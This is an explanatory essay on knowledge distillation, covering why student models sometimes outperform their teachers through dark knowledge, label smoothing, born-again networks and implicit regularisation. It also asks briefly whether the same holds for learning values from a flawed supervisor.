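# Why distilled students outperform their teachers, and whether the same holds for values

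## Distillation and what it means for a student to outperform its teacher

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to make small models that behave like large ones but cost less to run. Researchers have repeatedly found that a student sometimes becomes more accurate than its teacher, which the description of the method gives no reason to expect. This matters outside engineering because people now train AI systems that outperform them at some of the tasks they are supervising. A student that can improve on a flawed teacher's skill may or may not also improve on a flawed teacher's judgement of what is worth doing.

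A model learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with the answer the model should give, called the training label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit the labels. Test error is the share of wrong answers the model gives on examples it wasn't trained on. Large language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task or style of behaviour.

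### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. An ordinary training label is a hard label, which specifies a single answer. A teacher can instead supply a soft label, its full set of probabilities, which the student trains to reproduce.

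Training lowers the loss, which is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. If the teacher gives answer i probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, the loss is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. It is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Confident teachers raise a difficulty. When nearly all the probability sits on one answer, the rest of the soft label hardly affects the loss. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

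pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher T spreads the probability more evenly. Teacher and student both use the higher temperature during training, and the student goes back to T = 1 afterwards.

For example, a teacher classifying a photograph of a dog might assign logits of 4 to dog, 2 to wolf and 0 to cat. Two students, A and B, are equally sure that the photograph shows a dog and differ only in which animal they rank second.

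| Answer | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student A, T = 1 | Student B, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Wolf | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Cat | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.114 |

With the hard label "dog", both students have the same loss, −log 0.844, or 0.17 (using natural logarithms). With the teacher's soft label, A's loss is 0.45 and B's is 0.55, against a minimum of 0.44 for an exact copy of the teacher. Raising the temperature to 2 and multiplying the loss by T² widens the difference from 0.10 to 0.31. Multiplying by T² is standard because softening shrinks the training signal by about that factor.

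When correct labels are available, the student can learn from them as well. The full loss is then a weighted average:

loss = (1 − λ) × (cross-entropy with the correct label) + λ × T² × (cross-entropy with the teacher's soft label)

Hinton and colleagues got their best results with considerably less weight on the correct labels than on the teacher's. The same formula applies to language models, where the answer is the next token and the options are the whole vocabulary. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that they could drop the correct labels (λ = 1) without measurably worse results, and that a temperature of 1, which means no softening, gave the best students.

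With λ = 1, the loss does not depend on the correct answer. Even if the animal in the photograph is really a wolf, the student minimizes the loss by giving "dog" a probability of 0.867.

Distillation has different names depending on which model is more capable. In compression, the student is smaller than the teacher, and the aim is to lose as little capability as possible. In self-distillation, as Das and Sanghavi (2023) define it in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, the two models have the same architecture, so the teacher has no size advantage. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) reported in *Born-Again Neural Networks* that such students can still outperform their teachers. In weak supervision, the student is more capable than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used this arrangement in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with GPT-4 family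 models as students, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### Three standards of comparison

"The student outperforms" can mean that the student beats its teacher, or that it beats a twin, the same student trained on correct labels. In compression, the twin is a baseline that distillation has to beat to be worth the trouble. In weak supervision, researchers more often ask how close the student comes to the twin's score, which they call the strong ceiling, and matching it would count as complete success.

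In the original distillation experiments, the student outperformed the same network trained without a teacher, but it did not outperform the teacher. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network trained only on the correct labels made 146 errors. When the same small network also had to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74, about half as many.

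Weak supervision tends to produce the reverse pattern. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used small language models to label multiple-choice questions for larger ones, and reported scores for the teacher, student and twin. It also tested keeping only the labels that a separate small network rated most likely to be right.

| Student | Teacher | Twin trained on correct labels | Distilled student | What it beats |
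|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit network, Hinton and colleagues (test errors) | 67 | 146 | 74 | Its twin |
| OLMo2-13B taught by OLMo2-1B, unfiltered labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues (accuracy) | 43.1% | 81.2% | 74.7% | Its teacher |
| OLMo2-1B taught by itself, filtered labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues (accuracy) | 43.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% | Both |

The middle row leaves out the student's score before any of this training, when OLMo2-13B already scored 73.8%. A common measure in this field, the performance gap recovered (PGR) of Burns and colleagues, divides the student's lead over its supervisor by the ceiling's lead over the same supervisor. The trained student's PGR was 83%, but the untrained model's would have been 81%. A student that starts above its weak teacher can easily finish above it, so a result in weak supervision is hard to interpret without the untrained student's score.

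The last row also looks odd because labels from a teacher that is wrong more than half the time did as well as correct ones. Filtering partly explains this, since most of the labels that survived it were right. (Over all eight pairings of teacher and student, filtered labels were significantly better than correct ones in one case and statistically level in five.) But correct labels are not always the best training material, even in principle. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a simple example, in which an overly cautious learner outputs half of whatever number it trained on. If the right answer is 1, correct labels lead it to output 0.5, whereas a supervisor who wrongly says 2 leads it to output exactly 1, because the supervisor's error cancels the learner's own. "Ceiling" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what one training procedure achieves with correct labels,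 since a student can occasionally go above it.

How often a student outperforms its teacher seems to depend on how scarce data are. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) proved for a form of linear regression that weak labels can beat strong labels given the same number of examples, but cannot change the rate at which error falls as data accumulate. According to the summary of related work in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), the advantage in this kind of regression exists only when the model has more parameters than examples. With more examples than parameters, the ideal teacher is the true model. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues with language models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, some students beat their teachers, but distillation could not beat ordinary training on real text once both methods had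 enough data or computing power.

Whether a student outperforms a model trained without a teacher can also depend on the test. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studies distillation during pretraining. In one of its configurations, adding a teacher made the student 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data, but 1.6% better at predicting text from other sources and 0.7% better on downstream tasks.

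### Why a gain requires an imperfect copy

A student that reproduced its teacher's answer to every question would get the same questions right and wrong. Burns and colleagues note that if student and supervisor agree on all test inputs, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is zero. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student can beat its teacher in self-distillation only by failing at the distillation procedure. When they achieved over 99% agreement between two small digit classifiers, the student did not outperform its teacher.

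Suppose a teacher answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and the student's answers differ from the teacher's on 10 questions. On 6 of those the teacher was wrong and the student is right, on 3 the teacher was right and the student is wrong, and on the last one both are wrong. The student scores 80 + 6 − 3 = 83. Its gain is the number of errors it removes minus the number it adds, so the gain can't exceed the number of disagreements. If the student disagreed at random, it would change on average four correct answers for every wrong one, because the teacher is right 80% of the time. To outperform the teacher, the student has to disagree disproportionately often where the teacher is wrong. It is puzzling that students manage this, because a pure distillation loss doesn't mark which of the teacher's answers are mistakes.

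A student outperforming its teacher is less puzzling when the loss includes correct labels, as it did for the students that Furlanello and colleagues trained, because the labels are a second source of information. The puzzle remains when the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. A student can also match its teacher on every training example and still differ from it on new examples, which are the ones that matter for judging performance.

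*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (Li and He, 2026) derives a general version of the argument for the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on its training data. Under the paper's assumptions, the student's gap is at least a fixed fraction of the teacher's, minus a term that grows with the distance between the two models' training processes. So if the teacher's gap is large, the student can have a much smaller one only if its training process diverges from the teacher's. The theorem allows a student that diverges to do either better or worse.

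Das and Sanghavi worked out exactly when a student's departures from its teacher can correct the teacher's mistakes in one case, regression on noisy labels. As the student puts more weight on the teacher's predictions, random noise in the original labels causes less of its error, but its estimate drifts further from the true answer in a consistent direction. The student outperforms its teacher when the drop in random error is larger than the rise in this systematic error. In their classification experiments, students that saw only the teacher's predictions gained nothing when the original labels were clean, and gained more as the researchers corrupted more of the labels.

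Lower fidelity to the teacher is not always better, because the relationship can reverse when students are compared with their label-trained twins. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students gained more over their twins the more closely they agreed with their teachers, although agreement always stayed below 100%. A student can therefore outperform its twin because of what it copied from the teacher, even if it outperforms the teacher because of what it failed to copy.

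### What counts as better

Computing 80 + 6 − 3 requires an answer key. Without one, an observer can see the ten disagreements but can't tell where the student corrected the teacher and where it introduced an error. Saying that a student outperforms its teacher therefore presupposes a standard of correctness that does not come from the teacher.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, show that a teacher's outputs alone can reveal little. Their mathematical model has a true rule, a teacher that lacks one ingredient of that rule, and a student that learns from the teacher. They prove that the course of the student's training and its measured distance from the teacher stay exactly the same however important the missing ingredient is, while the student's distance from the true rule grows with the ingredient's importance. An engineer who only watched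 the student converge on its teacher could not detect this growing error.

Many tasks have this independent standard. A chess puzzle has a best move, and a photograph shows a dog or a wolf regardless of what any model outputs. These are questions of capability, which is what a model can do. A value, as used here, is what a model tends to aim at with its abilities. Finding a security flaw in a program takes capability, while telling the program's owner about it when they would rather hear that all is well reflects a value. Burns and colleagues describe alignment as steering already capable models towards what people want from them.

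The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar distinction. Developers who follow it look for risks in a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's examples of risky capabilities include offensive cyber capabilities, and its examples of risky propensities include lawlessness and misalignment with human intent, according to the law firm BCLP.

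Correct answers are harder to find for values. Burns and colleagues could score their students because they chose tasks with known answers, and they note that nobody will have such answers for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Suppose a supervisor rewards reassuring reports about software, and the student it trains writes blunt ones. The student has outperformed its teacher if the supervisor wanted the truth and rewarded reassurance by mistake, but it has learned the task badly if the supervisor wanted reassurance. The labels are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence of what the supervisor intended.

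## Dark knowledge in the teacher's wrong answers

A classifier that recognises a photograph of a BMW still gives some probability to every wrong answer. Hinton and colleagues observed that "garbage truck" might get a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and that their ratio reflects how the network has learned to group things. Researchers call this information dark knowledge, and hard labels contain none of it.

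The ratios also differ between examples. A network might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse, because some 2s look like 3s and others look like 7s. Hinton and his co-authors proposed that soft labels help because they carry information about these resemblances, which a student trained on hard labels would have to work out from many examples.

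### A digit missing from the training data

In one experiment, researchers removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. The teacher had trained on all ten digits, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to that wrong answer on images of other digits. The student made 206 errors on the test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 test 3s. Most of the errors occurred because training had set the student's bias for 3, a number added to that class's logit for every image, far too low. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors in total and recognised 98.6% of the 3s. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best score on the test set, which makes the result look a little better than it should. Still, changing one number could not have produced that score unless the student had already learned a lot about the shape of a 3.

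A student trained only on 7s and 8s got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction. Soft labels also made up for missing data in speech recognition. A network trained with hard labels for 3% of the training data classified 44.5% of short slices of test audio correctly. With soft labels for the same 3%, produced by a network trained on the full set, accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 58.9% for hard labels on the full set.

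*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained students on soft labels for 65% of the examples their teacher had trained on. As a control, some students got labels shuffled among examples of the same class, which preserves the average resemblances between classes but destroys anything specific to one example. When the teacher had trained on relatively few examples, shuffling made little difference to the student's accuracy. With 200,000 examples, the students with intact labels soon became more accurate than those with shuffled labels. Soft labels can therefore transmit more about a teacher than its average output for each class.

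### Born-again networks

In all of these experiments, the teacher had trained on data that the student lacked. Furlanello and colleagues removed that advantage. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then trained a second network on the same images to match the first one's outputs, without raising the temperature. The second network had the same architecture but started from a different random seed. They called it a born-again network.

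Their main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. The networks were Wide-ResNets and DenseNets, two common types, and the numbers in their names give their depth and width. All figures are test error in per cent.

| Network | CIFAR-10 teacher | CIFAR-10 student | CIFAR-100 teacher | CIFAR-100 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-1 | 6.69 | 6.64 | 30.05 | 29.43 |
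| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 5.06 | 4.86 | 25.32 | 24.38 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 4.13 | 4.03 | 20.88 | 20.93 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.77 | 3.86 | 19.08 | 18.25 |
| DenseNet-112-33 | 3.84 | 3.61 | 18.25 | 16.95 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 3.81 | 3.50 | 17.69 | 16.69 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 3.48 | 3.49 | 17.16 | 16.36 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 3.37 | 3.54 | 16.87 | 16.00 |

On CIFAR-100, seven of the eight students outperformed their teachers, and the DenseNets gained 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. The results on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. Three of the eight students did worse than their teachers, including the students of the two most accurate teachers, and most of the gains and losses were fewer than 25 images out of 10,000.

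Some of the CIFAR-100 students also trained on the correct labels, but all four DenseNets did better with the teacher's outputs alone. Furlanello and colleagues note that their teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images, so the soft labels nearly always identified the correct class, and they added the teacher's probabilities for the other classes. The researchers also trained two student language models on newspaper text, where the teachers were far from perfect on the training data. These students beat their teachers only when the loss also included the correct words.

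Each student can then teach the next. Three generations of DenseNet-80-80 had error rates of 16.26%, 16.30% and 15.50%, while DenseNet-90-60 went from 16.62% to 16.44% and then back up to 16.72%. The gains were uneven and soon levelled off.

### Splitting the training signal in two

To find out which part of the soft label was responsible, Furlanello and colleagues looked at how it changes the student during training. The student's probabilities satisfy log qⱼ = zⱼ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ), where z is a logit, and the teacher's probabilities pⱼ add up to one, so the distillation loss equals

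log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ

Its derivative with respect to any one logit is then

∂loss/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to the derivative of the loss, so it raises the logits of answers to which the student gives too little probability and lowers the others. With a soft label, the derivative is q − p for every answer, where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. With a hard label, it is q − 1 for the correct answer and q for each wrong one.

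The earlier teacher gave dog 0.867, wolf 0.117 and cat 0.016. If a student starts with a third on each, the hard label "dog" gives derivatives of −0.667 for dog and 0.333 for both wolf and cat. The soft label gives −0.533 for dog, 0.216 for wolf and 0.317 for cat. Training on the soft label therefore raises dog less than training on the hard label does, and it lowers cat more than wolf.

The derivatives always add up to zero, so the correct-answer term fixes the total downward push on the wrong answers. The wrong-answer terms only divide that push among them, and this division contains all of the dark knowledge, in the sense of which classes resemble each other.

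The correct-answer term also gives more weight to examples on which the teacher is confident, which might improve the student even if the wrong-answer probabilities were meaningless. In the example, the soft label's pull on "dog" is 0.8 times as strong as the hard label's. If the teacher had given "dog" a probability of only 0.5, the pull would have been 0.25 times as strong.

Furlanello and colleagues ran two tests based on this split. In the first, confidence weighting, they trained students on the correct hard labels and weighted each image by the teacher's highest probability for it, which discards every wrong-answer probability. In the second, shuffling, they trained students on soft labels that kept the highest probability in place and randomly permuted the rest, so wolf's 0.117 might move to cat. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-100.

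| Network | Teacher | Intact soft labels | Confidence weighting | Shuffled wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 17.12 | 16.34 |

Students with shuffled labels outperformed their teachers in all four cases and kept between 26% and 61% of the full gain, so part of the gain doesn't depend on information about which classes resemble each other. Confidence weighting was less reliable. It helped two networks, made no difference to one and harmed the largest.

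The exact shares are not very reliable because chance affects them. Furlanello and colleagues trained a second student from each teacher, changing only the random seed. For DenseNet-112-33, the second student's error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%, which would shrink the advantage of intact labels over shuffled ones from 0.89 percentage points to 0.23. The direction is more reliable, since intact labels did better than shuffled ones with both seeds in all four networks.

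### Soft labels as label smoothing

If shuffled labels still help, perhaps softness alone does some of the work. Label smoothing is an older technique that softens labels without a teacher. It takes a small share α of the probability away from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

smoothed label = (1 − α) × hard label + α/K

With three animals and α = 0.15, every photograph of a dog gets the label 0.90 dog, 0.05 wolf, 0.05 cat. Training on these labels is a form of regularisation, a change to training that discourages a model from fitting the peculiarities of its training examples. It stops the network from becoming ever more certain of answers it already gets right.

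Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* that distillation is mostly a learned version of label smoothing. The two losses have the same form, except that distillation uses the teacher's probabilities where label smoothing uses an even spread. They supported this with teachers that should have had little to teach. One had trained so briefly that it classified only 15.48% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, yet it raised the accuracy of a small network, MobileNetV2, from 68.38% to 70.65%. The fully trained version of the same teacher raised it only slightly further, to 71.05%.

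That teacher may still have contained some dark knowledge. Guessing would score 1% on CIFAR-100, and a network that can't tell a beaver from an otter may already separate animals from vehicles. The researchers also made a teacher by hand, which gave the correct class a probability of 0.99 and split the rest evenly among the other classes. They softened its output with a temperature of at least 20. Its labels didn't show which classes resemble each other, and they were the same for every image of a class, so they held no information about individual photographs either. MobileNetV2 reached 70.88% with this teacher, almost the same as with a real one, against 69.32% with ordinary label smoothing. Three other networks did slightly better with the handmade teacher than with a real one.

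Equal scores don't show that two methods work the same way, though, and several experiments have distinguished their mechanisms. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compared distillation with label smoothing on CIFAR-10 at the same average softness. Every student whose teacher was trained on hard labels beat the same network trained with label smoothing.

They then applied label smoothing to the teacher instead. This encourages a network to treat all wrong answers as equally wrong, so it should make the teacher's soft labels less informative even if the teacher becomes more accurate. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing had an error of 0.59%, compared with 0.67% for one trained with dropout, another regulariser. But its student had an error of 0.91%, compared with 0.74% for the dropout teacher's student. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues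 (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, found the same reversal on CIFAR-100. Smoothing raised the teacher's accuracy from 75.39% to 76.69% and lowered the student's from 76.00% to 75.02%. If only the softness of the labels mattered, students of the more accurate teachers should not have done worse.

This result has been disputed. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) quotes the finding of *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) that smoothing the teacher does not impair students. It attributes the disagreement partly to temperature. With a smoothed teacher, distilling at higher temperatures pulled the student's internal representations of images towards similar classes. The loss of information probably matters more in some set-ups than in others.

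Text classification experiments give a different reason not to simply equate distillation with label smoothing. Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, measured the entropy of trained models' predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability widely. Label smoothing raised entropy roughly three- to sixfold on four language tasks. Distillation from a larger model, or from one of the same size, lowered it in seven of eight comparisons, making those students more confident, whereas label smoothing is meant to make models less confident.

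Sultan takes this as support for the older view that distillation transfers knowledge. But in three of the four tasks, that knowledge can't be about which wrong answers most resemble the right one, because there is only one wrong answer. Self-distillation still improved accuracy on all three, for example from 81.0% to 82.3% at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Sultan ran each experiment with a single random seed, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

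### Confidence in individual examples

In a two-answer task, a teacher can still convey how clear-cut each example is. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, argued that much of the usefulness of soft labels comes from this variation between examples. A typical photograph of a dog should get a confident label and a blurred one a less confident label, whereas label smoothing treats them alike. They tuned self-distillation so that the correct answer got an average probability of about 0.85, the same as under label smoothing. Self-distillation was more accurate in every comparison across three image collections.

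They also designed a smoothing method that has no separate teacher and spreads the leftover probability evenly, but smooths the labels more for images the network is less sure about. It beat ordinary label smoothing in all but one comparison. Assigning the same range of smoothing to images at random worked much less well, so it isn't enough to vary the amount of smoothing without matching it to the network's uncertainty about each image.

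Tang and colleagues measured the separate contributions most directly. They made soft labels that each kept one part of a teacher's output. The confidence-only labels kept the teacher's probability for the correct answer on each image and spread the rest evenly across the wrong answers. The similarity-only labels gave every image of a class the same soft label, based on how alike the classes were in the teacher's final layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet is a much larger collection, with 1,000 classes.

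| Training labels | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 72.51 | 76.34 |
| Label smoothing | 73.87 | 76.83 |
| Similarity only | 74.30 | 76.95 |
| Confidence only | 75.08 | 77.00 |
| Similarity and confidence | 75.24 | 77.17 |
| Full distillation | 75.94 | 77.49 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 75.68 | 77.98 |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing gives about 40% of the gain from full distillation, and confidence-only labels give about 75%. Adding average class similarities to the confidence labels helps only slightly. Full distillation does better, perhaps because a real teacher's similarities vary from image to image. For example, only some 2s look like 7s. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) uses the term "dark knowledge" for this kind of sample-specific information. Not all of it is useful. When Tang and colleagues kept only the 25 largest of the teacher's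 100 probabilities and evened out the rest, the student improved further, to 76.17%.

Whether the teacher's confidence or its information about class similarity helps more depends on the data. Tang and colleagues also built an artificial task with 50 classes in 10 groups and varied how alike the classes within a group were. When the classes were unrelated, confidence-only labels (57.05%) beat full distillation (55.97%). At the highest similarity they reported, similarity-only labels overtook confidence-only labels, 57.20% to 56.25%.

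Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022) rank the ingredients differently in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*. They split the loss into a part for the correct class, which conveys how difficult an example is, and a part for the other classes. They argue that the second part is the main reason distillation works and that the standard loss suppresses it. The ranking may therefore depend on how researchers divide the loss as well as on the task.

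### Confusion without a teacher

These experiments compare scores, but Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, examined what changes inside the student. They trained 20 large teachers, 20 small students and 20 small networks without a teacher on CIFAR-100, and recorded which features (patterns of activity in the layer just before the output) each network used on each image. The networks without a teacher used an average of about 71 features per image, the students about 60 and the teachers about 59. The students mostly dropped features that appear in only a few images. This fits the view of soft labels as a regulariser. However, the students here were much smaller than their teachers, so the finding may not carry over to born-again networks.

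Kang and Kim also asked whether dark knowledge has to come from a teacher. They counted how often the small networks trained without a teacher mistook each class for each other class, and compared these counts with the teachers' average wrong-answer probabilities. The correlation was 0.85, but a stricter measure of overlap, which is 1 for identical patterns, was only 0.38. The broad pattern of resemblances seems to be a property of the photographs that even a small network can learn without a teacher, though the finer proportions differ.

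Kang and Kim then used a network's own confusions as its soft labels. With equal training time, accuracy rose from 75.86% to 76.85% for the smallest network, barely changed for two larger ones and fell slightly for a fourth. They did not test shuffled confusions, so the improvement could have come from the softness of the labels alone. Long stretches of training on confusion labels also lowered accuracy, in one run from 75.61% with hard labels to 66.34%. They suggest that this training had reinforced senseless confusions, such as between birds and cars.

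### What dark knowledge leaves unexplained

Dark knowledge explains the missing-digit student well, because the teacher was trained on 3s and the student could learn about them only from the teacher's outputs. It explains less about born-again networks. Their teachers learned which classes resemble each other from the same photographs that the students used, so the soft labels could only restate information already in the data. This does seem to help, since intact labels beat shuffled ones. But dark knowledge doesn't explain the gains with shuffled labels or on two-answer tasks. One possible explanation is that fitting a model to another model's outputs filters out noise. Another is that the student combines what its teacher learned with what it would have learned on its own from a new random start.

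Dark knowledge also doesn't explain how a student could correct wrong labels. The born-again teachers made almost no mistakes on the CIFAR training images, so their students had few to correct. But Müller and colleagues point out that in translation a student could learn its teacher's errors, because the models they examined predicted only about 80% of words correctly even on the training data.

This mechanism has less information to use when the student is learning values. A supervisor who only approves or rejects answers doesn't rank the wrong ones, though one who also reports confidence could still indicate which cases are clear. A fuller ranking would help only if it were sound. Suppose a supervisor scores three reports on a piece of software: a reassuring one, a blunt but accurate one and a fabricated one. If the supervisor dislikes bluntness almost as much as fabrication, the student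 will learn from the soft labels that the two are alike.

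## Implicit regularisation from fitting a second time

The second round of fitting may itself produce some of the gains that dark knowledge doesn't explain. Training tends to find simpler solutions before more complicated ones. A teacher's outputs already reflect that tendency, and a student trained on them simplifies them further. The result resembles stronger regularisation, but researchers call it implicit because nobody has increased a penalty. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses the effect in a setting simple enough to solve exactly.

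### What the second fit removes

The setting is close to kernel ridge regression, a method for fitting a curve to data. The method uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are, to find a function that comes close to the training labels without being too complicated. A function is complicated if it gives very different outputs for similar inputs.

Any set of training labels is a sum of basic patterns, which are the eigenvectors of the table of similarities between the training examples. Each pattern has an eigenvalue d. Patterns that change smoothly from one example to the next typically have large eigenvalues, and jagged ones have small eigenvalues. If the labels contain an amount z of some pattern, the fitted function contains the amount a that minimises

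(a − z)² + c × a²/d

The first term measures how badly the function misses the labels. The second is the penalty for complexity, and the constant c sets its strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = z × d/(d + c)

Fitting therefore multiplies each pattern by d/(d + c), which is close to 1 for strong patterns, where d is much larger than c, and close to 0 for weak ones. The student trains on a instead of z, so it multiplies each pattern by its fraction again. After t fits, each pattern's original amount in the labels has been multiplied by (d/(d + c))ᵗ. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) derives this fixed-penalty version and shows that the ratio of a stronger pattern to a weaker one grows with every round.

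For example, if three patterns have eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0.25, and c = 1, the fractions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the true rule is one unit of the strongest pattern, and noise has added one unit of each of the others. A fit that matched the true rule perfectly would contain 1, 0 and 0 units of the three patterns.

| Fit | Strong pattern (truth) | Middle pattern (noise) | Weak pattern (noise) | Squared error |
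|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (teacher) | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 2 (student) | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.122 |

Nearly all of the teacher's error is noise left in its fit. Each later fit shrinks that noise but also shrinks the strong pattern, so by the third student, which is the fourth fit, nearly all of the error comes from the part of the true pattern that has been lost. The first two students each improve on the fit before them, and the third begins to underfit.

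Raising the teacher's penalty can't replace the second fit, because no single penalty shrinks every pattern by the same amount as two fits do. To match two fits with penalty c, one fit would need a penalty of 2c + c²/d. With c = 1, that is 2.11 for the strong pattern, 3 for the middle one and 6 for the weak one. Repeated fitting therefore separates strong patterns from weak ones more sharply than a well-tuned teacher can. In this example, the best single penalty is about 3.1 and leaves an error of 0.131, whereas the third fit with c = 1 reaches 0.089.

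That only helps if the truth lies in the strong patterns. Suppose instead that the true rule is one unit of the middle pattern, and the noise is in the strong and weak ones. The teacher's error is then 1.10 and the student's is 1.22. The student keeps 81% of the noise in the strong pattern and only 25% of the truth. (Predicting zero everywhere would have an error of 1, so neither model is any use.)

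A second fit shrinks weak patterns more than strong ones, whether or not they are correct. This matters when supervisors make systematic mistakes. If people rate software reports a little higher whenever the tone is reassuring, the same error recurs across thousands of similar reports and probably behaves like a strong pattern. A second fit would then preserve it while weakening rarer and more intricate parts of what those people wanted.

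### Why the process eventually collapses

Mobahi and colleagues set an error tolerance and, in each round, find the simplest function whose mean squared error on the current labels stays within it. The penalty constant c takes whatever value achieves this, so it changes from round to round.

In the first example, a tolerance of 0.3 corresponds to c = 1 for the teacher. The teacher's outputs are smaller than the original labels, so the same tolerance allows a proportionally larger error, and c rises to about 62 for the student. By the third fit, the labels are so small that predicting zero everywhere is within the tolerance, and every later round also returns zero. With a fixed penalty, the patterns keep shrinking but never vanish.

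A smaller tolerance delays the collapse. Mobahi and colleagues proved that the process lasts at least (R − 1)/κ rounds, where R is the root-mean-square size of the labels divided by the square root of the tolerance, and κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. A tolerance of zero would prevent collapse, but each student would then reproduce its teacher's outputs exactly, without improving on them.

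They demonstrated this on 11 noisy points from a sine curve, where extra rounds first improved the fit and then flattened it, and the solution collapsed after the fourth fit. They also ran long chains of self-distillation with neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy rose and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell, as the theory predicts. Born-again networks had shown uneven gains over a few generations, but these chains were long enough to show a sustained decline.

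### Mixing in the original labels

So far, every student has trained only on its teacher's outputs, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the distillation loss. Borup and Andersen studied smaller values, which give the original labels a weight of 1 − λ. Any positive weight on these labels prevents collapse. If λ is the same in every round, the predictions on the training data converge to those of a single ordinary fit with penalty c/(1 − λ).

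In the first example, λ = 0.5 leads to a penalty of 2 and an error of 0.157. This is lower than the teacher's 0.300 but higher than the 0.089 from ignoring the labels for two rounds. Here the original labels limit the damage from too many rounds, but they also add back some of the noise each round.

Das and Sanghavi allowed λ to exceed 1. With λ = 1.5, the student's target is 1.5 times the teacher's output minus 0.5 times the original label, which they describe as "anti-learning" the labels. In the example, one round of this reduces the error to 0.072, lower than any number of rounds with λ = 1. The labels differ from the teacher's outputs mainly in the noise patterns, so moving the target past the teacher's output, away from the labels, removes more noise.

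They proved that the best λ rises with the amount of label noise and can exceed 1 when the noise is high. They also compared the best possible student with the best possible teacher, choosing the best penalty for each. The student outperforms the teacher if the true signal is larger in the stronger patterns and there is enough noise, but in other cases it gains nothing.

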